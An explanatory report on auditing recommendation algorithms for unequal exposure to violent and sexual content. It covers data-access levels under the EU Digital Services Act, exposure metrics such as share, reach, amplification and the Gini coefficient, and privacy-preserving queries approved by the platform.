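# Auditing recommendation algorithms for unequal exposure to violent and sexual content under restricted data access

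## What is audited and what auditors are allowed to see

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a platform shows each user. On a video platform, it fills the home feed and the queue that follows each video, and often orders search results. Some of the videos it shows are violent or sexual, and users may not all be shown the same amount of them. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) defines an algorithm audit as an evaluation of an algorithmic system for accountability. An auditor of a recommender wants to know how much violent and sexual material it showed, to whom, and whether a different design would have shown less. Nearly all the records that could answer these questions are on the platform's own servers.

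### One video, from upload to screen

When someone uploads a clip of a street fight, they supply the file, a title, a description and some tags, and the platform adds its own data. The French video platform Dailymotion, for example, says in its *Recommendation Tools Transparency Statement* (last updated in August 2025) that the inputs to its recommendations include transcripts and AI-generated metadata. Part of this record is public, since the title and the uploader's name appear on the video's page.

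Platforms next moderate the video, before publication, after it, or both. *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) describes the usual process. Software reduces the file to a short string, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known illegal material. Machine-learning classifiers sort the video into categories such as sexual content or terrorism. Human moderators review unclear cases, and users can trigger another review by reporting a video. Platforms do not release the classifiers' scores or the moderators' notes.

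Part of the moderation record is public in the EU. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to file a "statement of reasons" when they restrict an item. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counts about 3.8 billion statements over six months, from 367 platforms. Each statement gives the kind of restriction, the ground for it and the category of content. It doesn't include how many people had viewed the item before it was restricted, and platforms file no statement for items they leave alone. Auditors can therefore learn a good deal about what platforms take down, but almost nothing about exposure, meaning how much of a given kind of content a person or group is shown.

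A video that stays online after moderation may still be ineligible for recommendation. Dailymotion doesn't recommend videos to which it has restricted access because they are sensitive. If that holds in practice, the sensitive videos an auditor finds among its recommendations are ones that moderators missed or judged too mild to restrict. Platforms record ineligibility by marking the video in their internal systems.

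When a viewer opens the app, the recommender gathers a broad set of videos that might suit them and then scores each one. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray and colleagues, 2022) calls the first step candidate generation. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code for this process, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) follows a single post through it. X's software gathers about 1,700 candidates. A model predicts 15 kinds of engagement with each post, such as a like or a reply, and a weighted sum of the predictions gives the score. Multipliers then adjust the score. Under the default settings, for example, the score of a reply from an account the viewer does not follow is multiplied by 0.5625. Four filters can then drop posts that Grok, X's language model, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence, so moderation can also happen after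 ranking. The filters are off by default in the published code, and X has not released the settings it actually uses.

The recommender bases its predictions on other people's behaviour. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on algorithmic filtering, uses the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's description, in which the recommender estimates how users similar to a given user engaged with posts similar to a given post. Two viewers who never asked for fight videos can get different amounts of them because the users the software treats as similar to each viewer watched different things. The records of this stage, where the platform keeps them, are the candidate lists, the predictions, the final scores and the settings in force at the time.

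The last of these is the impression, one showing of one item to one user. A typical log entry records the viewer, the video, the time and often how long the viewer watched. Bekavac and Mayer found in X's code that, when a logging switch is on, the system counts how many left-, right- and neutral-labelled posts it served in each request and stores the count with the viewer's ID. The switch is off by default, but a platform could technically keep the same count for gore. To find out who sees violent content, someone has to join the impression log to the moderation labels and to what the platform knows about its viewers, such as age and gender.

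### Illegal, forbidden and merely sensitive

"Sensitive content" here means violent or sexual material, whether or not it is legal. Child sexual abuse material is illegal. Nudity between consenting adults is usually lawful, though many platforms forbid it. News footage of a beating or a suggestive dance may break neither the law nor platform rules and still be unsuitable for a child.

The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical manual for the DSA database, requires a platform to state whether it acted on content because it was illegal or because it was incompatible with the platform's terms. The platform may add that the content was both. Milder material appears in the database only when a platform restricts it without removing it, for example with an age limit or a label.

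Platforms restrict such material to different degrees. They remove some of it. Meta puts some behind a warning screen and shows some only to adults. Platforms also exclude material from recommendation while leaving it online. Facebook's *Recommendation Guidelines* (2020) list content that the company allows but does not recommend. Social Media Today reported that the list included sexually explicit or suggestive posts and posts that depict violence. TikTok, in a filing with California's attorney general, likewise separates its rules on what is allowed from its standards for the "For You" feed. A milder measure is demotion, in which a video can still be recommended but ranks lower. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) describe demotion as the usual treatment for "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking a rule.

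Platforms can also promote sensitive content, generally without meaning to. Facebook once gave emoji reactions, including the angry one, five times the weight of a like. Critics blamed the change for spreading violent content and misinformation, and according to Meßmer and Degeling, users received less problematic content after Facebook reversed it. X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid badge by four for their followers and by two for everyone else, regardless of what they posted. Facebook Reels sets aside a quota for new videos that few people have seen, according to *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024). Although none of these rules is about violence or sex, each can rank a violent or sexual video higher than it would otherwise have been, so reading a platform's content policy is a poor substitute for counting impressions.

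### Three meanings of unequal exposure

Suppose a platform shows violent videos 1,000 times in one day to 50 women and 50 men. If 900 of those showings go to the men, the difference in exposure between men and women is a group disparity.

Now suppose every viewer gets exactly ten showings, but 900 of the 1,000 showings are of the same video. Exposure is equal between viewers but unequal between items. Or suppose 100 videos get ten showings each, and one account uploaded 90 of them. Viewers and items are both equal, but one creator gets 900 showings. Inequality between items or between creators is called concentration, and it can be extreme even on a platform where no group of viewers sees more violence than any other.

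Different meanings of unequal exposure require different records. Auditors can measure concentration using only the total impressions for each video, which reveal little about any individual viewer, but to measure a group disparity they need records linking impressions to people, which are intimate personal data. Public view counts are of limited use for either because they usually combine views from recommendations with views from searches or shared links.

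### Five levels of access

At the lowest level of access, auditors work from outside the platform by collecting public pages automatically, running test accounts that imitate users, or asking real users to share what they saw. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) recommends working with real users to find out whether different kinds of people get different content. None of these methods requires the platform's agreement, though some platforms forbid automated collection in their terms. Auditors can see the public part of the upload record, the public moderation statements, and the impressions of their own accounts and volunteers. They cannot see anyone else's impressions or the platform's labels and scores, so they have to judge for themselves which videos are violent.

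Platforms answer automated requests for data through research interfaces. Under the DSA, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU count as "very large" and must give qualifying researchers access to whatever is publicly visible on their services, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). These interfaces give auditors the public upload record in bulk, along with any view and like counts the platform displays, but auditors do not learn who was shown what. They also have to trust, or check, that the data match what users see. The Weizenbaum Institute reports that in the first year researchers ran into inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data.

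With remote queries, auditors write code, the platform runs it on its own records, and only the result comes out. Auditors often test the code first on mock data, which is artificial or sample data with the same structure as the real data. Under per-query approval, the data owner reviews each analysis before it runs or before its result is released. Dailymotion's staff did this by hand in the audit that is this report's main worked case. Under policy-based access control, the owner sets rules in advance on who may ask, which fields they may use and what form a result may take. Remote queries can in principle use every record the fight video generated, including impressions joined to labels and to viewers' ages. But auditors normally see only totals and averages, and only for questions that the reviewer or the rules allow.

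Differential privacy is one way to make such results safe to release. The platform adds random noise to each result, which sets a mathematical limit on how much the result can reveal about any one person. If 4,007 viewers under 18 saw a certain video, for example, the platform might report 4,012. The noise is large enough that the answer would look much the same with or without any particular viewer in the data. Someone who asked many overlapping questions could average the noise away, so the platform also sets a privacy budget, which caps the total privacy loss across all queries, and stops answering when auditors have used it up. Zaccour and colleagues note that Apple, LinkedIn, Meta and the US Census Bureau have all used the technique. It makes small groups harder to study, because noise that barely changes a count of 4,000 can swamp a count of ten.

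Record-level access lets auditors see individual rows of data, typically in a secure environment that the platform or a third party runs and that the data cannot leave. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) provides for this among other arrangements. It applies to vetted researchers, whom a national regulator approves under Article 40 of the DSA to obtain non-public data from very large platforms. Its examples of what they may request include individual-level content exposure, the data behind personalised recommendations, the results of past experiments and archives of moderated content. These cover most of the steps from upload to impression. Platforms may not restrict the researchers' analytical tools unless the terms of access allow it, and an auditor who notices something odd can usually investigate it without making a new request. However,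 the auditor cannot change the recommender to test the effect.

With full internal access, auditors can see every record above, read the models and live settings, and run experiments, for instance by turning off one boost for a random half of viewers. Such experiments create a new record of the impressions that comparable viewers get under a different design. This record provides the clearest evidence that the recommender, rather than viewers' own tastes, causes a difference in exposure.

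The levels are not strictly ordered. An auditor with complete logs still has no proof of what appeared on anyone's screen, which a test account records directly. Published source code does not fit on this scale. It contains no record of what users were shown, and Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 points at which X's running code depends on something X did not release, including the ranking models and engagement weights.

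### Who does the auditing

A platform's own staff carry out internal audits. In a contracted audit, the platform pays an outside firm. Third-party auditors have no contract with the platform; they may be academics, journalists, civil-society groups or regulators. Meßmer and Degeling find all three types in the DSA, which requires very large platforms to assess their own risks, commission compliance audits, and give vetted researchers and regulators access to data. Internal auditors can usually see the most but have the weakest claim to independence. Third parties tend to be the most independent and see the least, though a third party whose queries the platform agrees to run may reach records that no outside observer could.

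Zaccour and colleagues observe that platforms and other audited organisations mostly grant access to data on their own terms, regardless of what the research needs. There are three main views on how auditors should respond. The first is that they should accept the platform's control and submit queries for its approval, because only the platform has the complete record of who was shown what. The second is that they should gather evidence the platform does not control, through test accounts and data donated by users, because a company that can reject queries can also influence what an audit finds. The third is that the law should compel platforms to open their records, so that audits don't depend on the company's goodwill or on the little that outsiders can observe.

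## How unequal exposure is calculated

Two auditors with the same impression records can reach opposite conclusions about a platform, because exposure has several reasonable formulas and they often disagree. Suppose a platform has two groups of viewers, A and B, and that every video carries a correct label, which real audits can't take for granted. In one week its recommender produces these totals:

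| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Impressions | 600,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sensitive impressions | 12,000 | 16,000 | 28,000 |
| Sensitive share | 2% | 4% | 2.8% |

### The share of impressions

The last row of the table uses the simplest measure:

sensitive share = sensitive impressions ÷ all impressions

The pooled share, 2.8%, is closer to group A's because group A gets more of the impressions. If group B became more active and received 60% of impressions, the pooled share would rise to 3.2%, even though neither group's feed had changed. A platform-wide figure can therefore get better or worse for reasons unrelated to the recommender.

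Platforms calculate the same quantity under the name "prevalence". Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does it. If item j received Cⱼ impressions in a day, and Yⱼ is 1 when the item breaks a given policy and 0 when it doesn't, then

prevalence = Σ CⱼYⱼ ÷ Σ Cⱼ

For a single country or other segment of viewers, Pinterest replaces Cⱼ with the impressions from that segment. The calculation needs only each item's total for each segment, so an auditor could do it without seeing any person's history if the platform had already sorted the impressions by segment.

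Pinterest can't label everything it shows, so each day it draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection depends on its impressions and on a risk score from an existing safety model. A language model labels the sample, and the prevalence formula then gives less weight to items that were more likely to be picked, which corrects for oversampling risky material. In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violating items as sampling by impressions alone, for the same number of labels. Pinterest has published the method but keeps the actual prevalence levels confidential.

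Any sample adds uncertainty. With n independent labelled impressions and a measured share p, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). An auditor who labelled 1,000 impressions from each group would get about 2% ± 0.9 percentage points for group A and 4% ± 1.2 percentage points for group B. The difference would be 2 ± 1.5 percentage points, which is enough to conclude that group B sees more, but not whether it sees a quarter more or several times as much.

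Impressions from the same account aren't independent, so the true margin of error is wider than a calculation assuming independence gives. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) accounted for this in part of their audit by resampling accounts first and then the videos within each account. Most intervals barely changed, though the widest grew by 85%. The audit had only three accounts for each combination of age and country, too few to show much about how real users differ.

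### What counts as one exposure

An impression can be very brief. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, counted a tweet as seen once half of it had been on screen for half a second. Measuring exposure by viewing time instead can give a very different result. Suppose sensitive videos make up 2% of group A's impressions and 4% of group B's. If group A's viewers skip sensitive videos after 3 seconds and watch everything else for 30, while group B's viewers watch everything for 30, sensitive videos take up 0.2% of group A's viewing time and 4% of group B's. The ratio between the groups rises from 2 to about 20. Part of that gap comes from the viewers' own choices, so viewing time is a better measure of what people took in than of what the recommender offered them.

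Auditors who run test (sock-puppet) accounts have no real viewing times, so they must guess how much attention each post would get. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, weighted each post on X by its position in the feed, assuming that the top 20% of a feed gets 70% of the attention. In a feed of 500 posts, the hundredth post then has about 0.3 times the weight of the first. They based this assumption on research into how views are spread over an account's videos on TikTok and YouTube, which is rather different from how far people scroll on X.

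Some studies measure what users could have seen. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), which uses data donated by users, reports that political content made up about 18% of their "potential exposure". An auditor can't compare that figure directly with a share of impressions, because the recommender may have shown users a much larger or smaller proportion of political content.

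A single share can also combine kinds of content that should be measured separately. When Saffari and Pierri's accounts for 13-year-olds in Sweden only scrolled, 23.7% of the content they were shown was harmful, under a broad definition that included gambling and disordered eating. Content that TikTok restricts to adults made up 8.6 points of this, compared with 24.5 points for the accounts of 40-year-olds. The other 15.1 points were content TikTok bans for everyone, the highest such figure for any age and country in the audit. The age restrictions seem to have had some effect and the general ban seems to have worked badly, but the 23.7% total doesn't show either.

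### How many people see any

None of these shares depends on how the sensitive impressions fall on people. Group A's 12,000 could be one each for 12,000 users, or 100 each for 120 users. The share is 2% either way. The measure that separates the two cases is reach:

reach = users with at least one sensitive impression ÷ all users

Reach is 60% in the first case and 0.6% in the second. A policy on accidental exposure would mostly address the first case, and a policy on heavy exposure would mostly address the second.

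Comparing groups by reach instead of share can reverse the result. Suppose group A's sensitive impressions fall on 12,000 users, while group B's 16,000 go to 400 users who see 40 each. Group B's share is still twice group A's, but its reach is only 4%, compared with 60% for group A.

Reach also grows with the amount people watch. If every video shown has the same independent chance p of being sensitive, someone who sees n videos has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of seeing at least one sensitive video. After 40 videos, that chance is 55% at group A's rate and 80% at group B's. After 200, it is 98% for A and almost 100% for B. Over a long enough period, nearly everyone in both groups has seen some sensitive content, so reach is nearly the same for both.

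*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) audited TikTok's mental-health recommendations. Potentially harmful videos made up 22.5% of recommendations to accounts that engaged with mental-health videos, roughly twice the share for accounts that avoided them. But between 98.5% and 100% of sessions included at least one potentially harmful video among the first 40, whatever the account's behaviour, so checking only whether exposure occurred would barely distinguish the accounts. The audit therefore also plotted the fraction of sessions still free of such videos after each recommendation, which shows whether and how soon exposure begins.

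Dobi and colleagues define reach as the fraction of a day's active users who saw at least one violating impression, but they leave measuring it to future work because it requires data on individual users. Outside auditors face the same obstacle when a platform releases only item totals. They can calculate shares from those totals but not reach, even if the totals are broken down by age or gender.

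Neither an average nor a yes-or-no count shows the full distribution of exposure across users. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a large experiment on a social media platform, divided users into fifths by how much toxic content they had seen before the intervention. The intervention cut exposure by the largest percentage among users who had seen the most, which the average effect alone would not have shown.

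### Comparing groups

Auditors can compare two groups by subtraction or division. If group A's share is 2% and group B's is 4%, group B's is 2 percentage points higher and twice as large. Auditors should report both the difference and the ratio, because one can be large when the other is small. Shares of 0.01% and 0.03% have a ratio of 3, but they differ by only 2 impressions in 10,000. Shares of 40% and 42% differ by 2 points, but their ratio is only 1.05. In Saffari and Pierri's audit, the harmful share for 19-year-olds' accounts was 48.6% in Italy and 22.5% in France, a large gap on both measures, with a difference of 26 points and a ratio of 2.2.

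With six age groups there are fifteen pairs to compare, and a single summary becomes useful. Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, use two. The mean absolute deviation is the average distance between each group's figure and the average of all the groups' figures. For shares of 2% and 4%, the average is 3%, each group is 1 point away from it, and so the deviation is 1 point. The inverse min/max is

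1 − (lowest group's figure ÷ highest group's figure)

which here is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Both are zero when all groups are equal. The mean absolute deviation doubles if every group's exposure doubles, while the inverse min/max stays the same. The inverse min/max ignores every group except the two extremes, so one small group with a noisy estimate can determine the result. Neither takes account of group size, which is why the average above is 3% and not the pooled 2.8%.

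Researchers usually define a recommender's fairness to users by how useful its recommendations are to them, and define its fairness to items by how much exposure the items get, according to *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026). *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (2025) draws the same distinction. Under this definition of fairness to users, a recommender that predicts both groups' clicks equally well is fair, no matter how much violence it shows group B.

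Statistical parity, an older idea from the fairness literature, fits better. *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Vassøy and Langseth, 2023) defines it as a given outcome being equally probable in every group. If the outcome is "this impression is sensitive", the two probabilities are 2% and 4%, so the platform fails the test. The difference may not be unfair, though, because group B may have asked for these videos. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) treats only unwanted exposure as harm. This is closer to what most people object to, but measuring it requires a record of what each viewer wanted, which impression logs don't contain.

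### Amplification against a baseline

Amplification compares what the recommender showed with what some alternative would have shown:

amplification = observed sensitive share ÷ baseline sensitive share

Suppose 4% of the videos eligible for recommendation are sensitive, so that picking videos at random would produce a share of 4%. The actual pooled share is 2.8%, so amplification is 0.7, and the recommender suppresses sensitive content overall. Amplification is 0.5 for group A and 1.0 for group B. The platform can truthfully say that it shows no group more sensitive content than random selection would, even though group B sees twice as much as group A.

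The result depends heavily on the baseline. If sensitive content makes up 2.8% of the observed feed and would have made up 2% of a feed in order of upload, the amplification is 1.4. A random pick from the catalogue is easy to define, but nobody would use such a feed, and outsiders usually can't calculate what it would contain. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* that external audits lack data on content that was eligible but never shown.

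Huszár and colleagues had a better baseline, because they worked with Twitter's own records. When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on a chronological one. The researchers compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked timeline, and defined amplification by reach:

amplification ratio = (reach in the ranked group ÷ reach in the chronological group) − 1

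after adjusting for the sizes of the two groups. Zero means no amplification, and 200% means three times the audience. (On this scale, the 0.7 above would be −30%.) Tweets by Canada's Liberals came out at 43% and those by its Conservatives at 167%. The comparison probably understates the effect of ranking, because people with chronological timelines still saw posts that other users had found through the ranked one and shared.

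Measured amplification also depends on whether the audit counts single accounts or whole groups. Huszár and colleagues found more amplification of the mainstream right in six of seven countries when they measured whole parties, but party made no significant difference when they measured politicians individually. Both results can be true because a group's reach depends on how much its members' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians each reach the same 100 people in chronological feeds, and each reaches 150 in ranked feeds. Each is amplified by 50%. Their party is also amplified by 50% if their ranked audiences are identical, but if those audiences have no one in common, the party reaches 300 people and is amplified by 200%. Similarly, ranking may only modestly increase the audience of each violent video while tripling the number of people who see at least one.

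Many recommended posts come from accounts the user doesn't follow, so a chronological feed of followed accounts can't serve as a baseline for them. Ye and colleagues instead compared 30 left-leaning and 30 right-leaning sock-puppet accounts with 30 politically balanced ones. They also added 1 to the ratio's numerator and denominator, which avoids division by zero but understates differences when the rates are low. If an author appears 0.3 times per 1,000 posts for one group and 0.1 times for the other, the plain ratio is 3, an amplification of 200%, but their formula gives 18%. The formula would also understate differences in exposure to violent videos, which are rare in most feeds.

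Auditors can subtract the baseline instead of dividing by it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) measures an account's amplification as its number of tweets in users' engagement-ranked timelines minus its number in their chronological ones. Large accounts score higher on this measure because a rise from 1,000 tweets to 1,100 counts for more than a rise from 1 to 50.

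The baseline can also be another version of the recommender. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pinterest experiment that filtered out items with high scores for an undisclosed category. The category's share was 3.61% for users with the normal settings and 2.91% for those with the filter, a relative fall of 19%. A cheaper method based on an existing model's scores put the fall at 27%.

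All of these formulas except the two based on counts of tweets or people use shares, and a share can fall while exposure rises. For example, people might get bored of a chronological feed sooner, so that it produces 500,000 impressions while the recommender produces 1,000,000. If 3% of the chronological feed's impressions and 2.8% of the recommender's are sensitive, the recommender has the lower share but delivers 28,000 sensitive impressions instead of 15,000.

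### Concentration over videos and creators

To calculate concentration, auditors need only the total impressions for each video or creator. Suppose six creators' videos get 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 50 impressions. The Lorenz curve plots the running share of impressions, starting with the least-viewed creator. The bottom creator has 5% of the impressions, the bottom two have 15%, the bottom three 30%, the bottom four 50%, the bottom five 75%, and all six 100%. If every creator had the same number of impressions, the curve would be a straight diagonal line.

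The Gini coefficient is the area between that line and the curve, divided by the whole area under the line. With n creators in ascending order, where the creator in position i has rᵢ impressions,

Gini = Σ (2i − n − 1) rᵢ ÷ (n Σ rᵢ)

For the six creators, this is 300 ÷ 1,200, or 0.25. A top-share measure is even simpler. It is the percentage of all impressions that goes to the top group of creators, such as the top 1%. Here the top third of creators receives half of the impressions.

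The main work applying these measures to social media came from inside Twitter. In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022) counted the impressions, likes, retweets and other responses received by each of more than 100 million people who had tweeted in August 2021. For every kind of response, the Gini coefficient was above 0.95 and the top 1% of authors received more than 70% of the total. Impressions were less concentrated for posts from accounts the reader followed than for posts the algorithm had found elsewhere.

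Lazovich and colleagues preferred the top share to the Gini coefficient because it varied more between distributions and because a statement like "the top 1% of authors get 70% of impressions" is easy to understand, whereas few people know what a change of 0.02 in the Gini means. The ratio between the top and bottom fifths could be calculated only for impressions. On every other measure, the bottom fifth of authors had received nothing, so the ratio required dividing by zero. The same would happen with exposure to violent content wherever most viewers see none.

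The Gini coefficient also depends on which creators the auditor counts. Adding six creators with no impressions to the example raises it from 0.25 to 0.625, even though the original six have the same impressions as before. Lazovich and colleagues included authors who had received no responses. Ye and colleagues counted only authors who appeared in a given account's feed, and their average Gini was above 0.45. Comparing the two studies' Gini coefficients therefore can't show whether Twitter became more equal between 2021 and 2024.

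Measures of concentration, like measures of amplification, need a baseline. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found a Gini coefficient of 0.72 for the number of tweets published by the accounts its volunteers followed and 0.83 for the tweets the volunteers were shown, so most of the inequality existed before the recommender acted. Morini and colleagues, who simulated a network of 1,000 users under seven recommenders, also use a baseline, subtracting the Gini of a chronological feed from that of each recommender. Impressions were concentrated on fewer posts than in the chronological feed when the recommender ranked by popularity, and spread more widely when it recommended what similar users had liked.

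The Gini formula accepts any list of non-negative numbers, so an auditor with data on viewers could apply it to them. If group A's 12,000 sensitive impressions fall on 12,000 of its 20,000 users, one each, the Gini across viewers is 0.40. If they fall on only 120 users, 100 each, it is 0.994. The first case is far more equal, but a hundred times as many people have seen something violent or sexual. Lazovich and colleagues warn that inequality measures are most useful when less skew is an improvement. That is plausibly true for authors seeking an audience, but often not for viewers exposed to violence. Lazovich and colleagues also say that these measures can't replace comparisons between groups.

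### Whether concentration can stand in for group disparity

Replacing them would still be convenient, because platforms often don't know their users' race or gender, or won't release it. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of inequality rise and fall together.

They begin with an example showing that they need not. Six people in two groups share out 200 units of some resource. The following amounts reproduce the published results:

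| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gini | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 20, 30 | 40, 50, 50 | 0.25 | 13.33 |
| After one swap between groups | 50, 20, 30 | 40, 50, 10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| After transfers within groups | 20, 20, 20 | 45, 50, 45 | 0.21 | 13.33 |

Swapping the first and last person's amounts gives the groups equal averages, but the Gini stays at 0.25 because the list of amounts is the same. The transfers within groups lower the Gini without changing the gap between groups.

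Ghosh and colleagues used a set of Twitter accounts that other researchers had matched to US voter records, which list each person's age, gender, race and political affiliation. They kept authors who had tweeted in every month of 2021, which left 174,600 authors and 269 million tweets. For each day of the year, they added up the likes and retweets each author received and calculated the Gini coefficient and the top 1% share. They also calculated each group's average and used these averages to calculate the mean absolute deviation and the inverse min/max. Finally, they computed rank correlations across days between the concentration measures and the group measures. These correlations are close to 1 if the days with the most concentration also have the largest group disparities.

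The correlations between concentration and the mean absolute deviation reached 0.61 for single attributes such as age, and 0.78 for pairs such as age and gender. Correlations with the inverse min/max were weaker. For political affiliation alone, the correlations were low and not statistically significant. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that concentration can be a useful proxy for the average disparity between groups when auditors cannot measure that disparity directly.

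Some of this correlation may be arithmetic. When one author's tweet goes viral, it raises that day's top 1% share and the average for the author's group, and the higher average usually raises the mean absolute deviation. The effect would be larger in the smaller groups formed by pairs of attributes, where the correlations were highest, and weaker for a measure that ignores the overall level of engagement, such as the inverse min/max. The study doesn't test this explanation. A correlation across days on one platform also doesn't show that a redesign that lowered concentration would narrow the gaps between groups.

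For an audit of violent and sexual content, the larger difficulty is that the study measured the engagement authors received. Likes and retweets depend on readers' choices as well as on the recommender, and Ghosh and colleagues used them because impressions weren't public. The study grouped authors rather than readers, so a finding that attention was more evenly spread among male and female authors on some days doesn't show whether men and women were shown the same things. The study also didn't separate violent or sexual tweets from the rest. It therefore doesn't justify using the Gini coefficient of a platform's videos, which the Dailymotion audit reports, in place of data on who watched them. Ghosh and colleagues list impressions and the content of readers' timelines as subjects for future research.

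## The case for queries approved by the platform

Ghosh and colleagues counted likes and retweets because Twitter's impression records weren't public. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source privacy software, thinks outsiders can get answers from such records without the company handing them over. Its program PySyft lets an auditor's code run on the company's server, and only the result leaves. LinkedIn and Dailymotion opened impression logs to outside queries this way in a pilot for the Christchurch Call, a group of governments and technology companies that works against violent extremist content online.

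The first argument for approved queries is that they draw on the platform's logs, which cover all users, while a test account records only what the platform recommended to an invented person. OpenMined's 2023 tutorial *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* calls logs of real use the "gold-standard evidence" of a system's influence on the world. The difference is large for rare material. If one impression in 2,000 is violent, a test account that watches 200 videos a day will be shown a violent one about every ten days, whereas a log of 10 million impressions will contain about 5,000.

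The other argument for approved queries is that companies will agree to more scrutiny if they keep control. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025), both at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue that companies have refused outside researchers largely out of legitimate concern for privacy, security and intellectual property. They think software like PySyft can now meet those concerns, which would leave companies much less reason to refuse.

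### What the platforms are protecting

User privacy is the most obvious concern. A record of what someone watched and when can reveal their sexuality or state of mind. When Twitter published the amplification study by Huszár and colleagues, it released only aggregate data because the underlying records showed how individuals used the service. Twitter later acknowledged that this limited other researchers' ability to replicate the study or investigate further.

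Security is a separate problem, because some systems stop working once people know how they work. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* gives the example of a spam detector, which spammers could evade if they could study it. Similarly, an uploader who knew the exact score at which a filter makes violent videos ineligible for recommendation could trim a clip until it scored just below that threshold.

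Platforms also consider their ranking models and the data behind them trade secrets. Confidentiality agreements offer limited protection because a company can hardly control what people do with information once they have it, as OpenMined's tutorial points out.

Older forms of access address these concerns by restricting the researcher. At the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, researchers enter a secure building without their own electronics, write their analysis there and leave without the results. An employee reviews the work and sends them whatever is approved. A company can instead build a custom interface (an API) that answers a fixed set of questions, but every new kind of question needs new engineering. Data clean rooms give researchers access for a fixed period and then delete both the data and the code, which makes the study hard to repeat. OpenMined's *New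 Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* adds that researchers using these methods have had to take on significant legal liability.

PySyft's designers wanted to combine the freedom of on-site work with the reach of an API. Since researchers never hold the raw data, they can't leak it. This lowers their legal risk, though OpenMined's claim that it removed their liability altogether is probably too strong, since a company could still dispute what a researcher publishes. Beers and Toner report that the pilot at Dailymotion avoided the extensive legal review that such projects usually need.

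### From mock data to an answer

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether viewers under 18 get a larger share of violent impressions than adults do. The platform first starts a PySyft server on its own infrastructure. It then loads the impression log onto the server, along with mock data, a description of the dataset and the name of someone who can answer questions about it.

The auditor creates an account, browses the available datasets and downloads the mock version. They can then write ordinary Python on their own computer, such as a function that calculates the share of violent impressions in each age group. If the code crashes because the age column holds text instead of numbers, they find out without touching anyone's data.

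Next, the auditor attaches the function to the dataset it should run on and submits it with an explanation of the project's purpose. The platform's staff read the code and can try it on the mock data. In OpenMined's tutorial, they then run it on the real log, look at the result, and approve the request by depositing the result for the auditor to download. They therefore know what an audit has found before they decide whether to release it.

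Auditors often have to revise a query before it is approved. The platform's staff may explain that a column doesn't mean what the auditor thought, or ask for broader age groups. Each time the code changes, the auditor has to submit another request.

This is the simplest of five configurations that OpenMined describes. The platform doesn't have to trust the auditor, but the auditor never sees the log and so has to trust that it is genuine and complete. OpenMined acknowledges this limitation and proposes more elaborate configurations with ways to verify the data.

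Some of those configurations would also let auditors combine records from several organisations, which the Christchurch Call pilot didn't attempt. If a platform doesn't know its users' gender but another organisation does, for example, both could load their data into a secure enclave, a chip that can prove which program it is running. Each could veto any use of its own records. This would help with the problem that led Ghosh and colleagues to look for a stand-in for group disparity.

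### Human reviewers and automatic rules

OpenMined's tutorial allows approval "through manual review or an automatic process", and the choice matters to the auditor. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) gives sample code for both. The automatic policy, written for health data, accepts requests only from email addresses at a trusted organisation, blocks personal information in the output, requires at least 100 participants and allows aggregate functions. The other sample requires manual approval of every query.

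A query for the average violence score in each age group, with thousands of viewers per group, should pass whether software or a human reviewer checks it. A list of the 50 most recommended violent videos would fail an automated rule that allows only aggregates, even if the titles are public, but a human reviewer could see that the list exposes no viewer and approve it. If the auditor asked for results by age, region and hour, some groups might contain only 30 people. Software that requires at least 100 people per group would reject those groups, while a reviewer might suggest merging some regions.

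Human reviewers are worse at spotting queries that are harmless separately but revealing together. Suppose one query counts the violent videos watched last week by all viewers in Lyon, and another leaves out viewers with a particular birthday and postcode. If only one person fits the exception, subtracting the second total from the first gives that person's count. A reviewer who reads requests one at a time could easily miss this, and a minimum group size wouldn't prevent it, because both totals cover thousands of people. Differential privacy protects against it by adding enough noise to the totals to hide one person's count.

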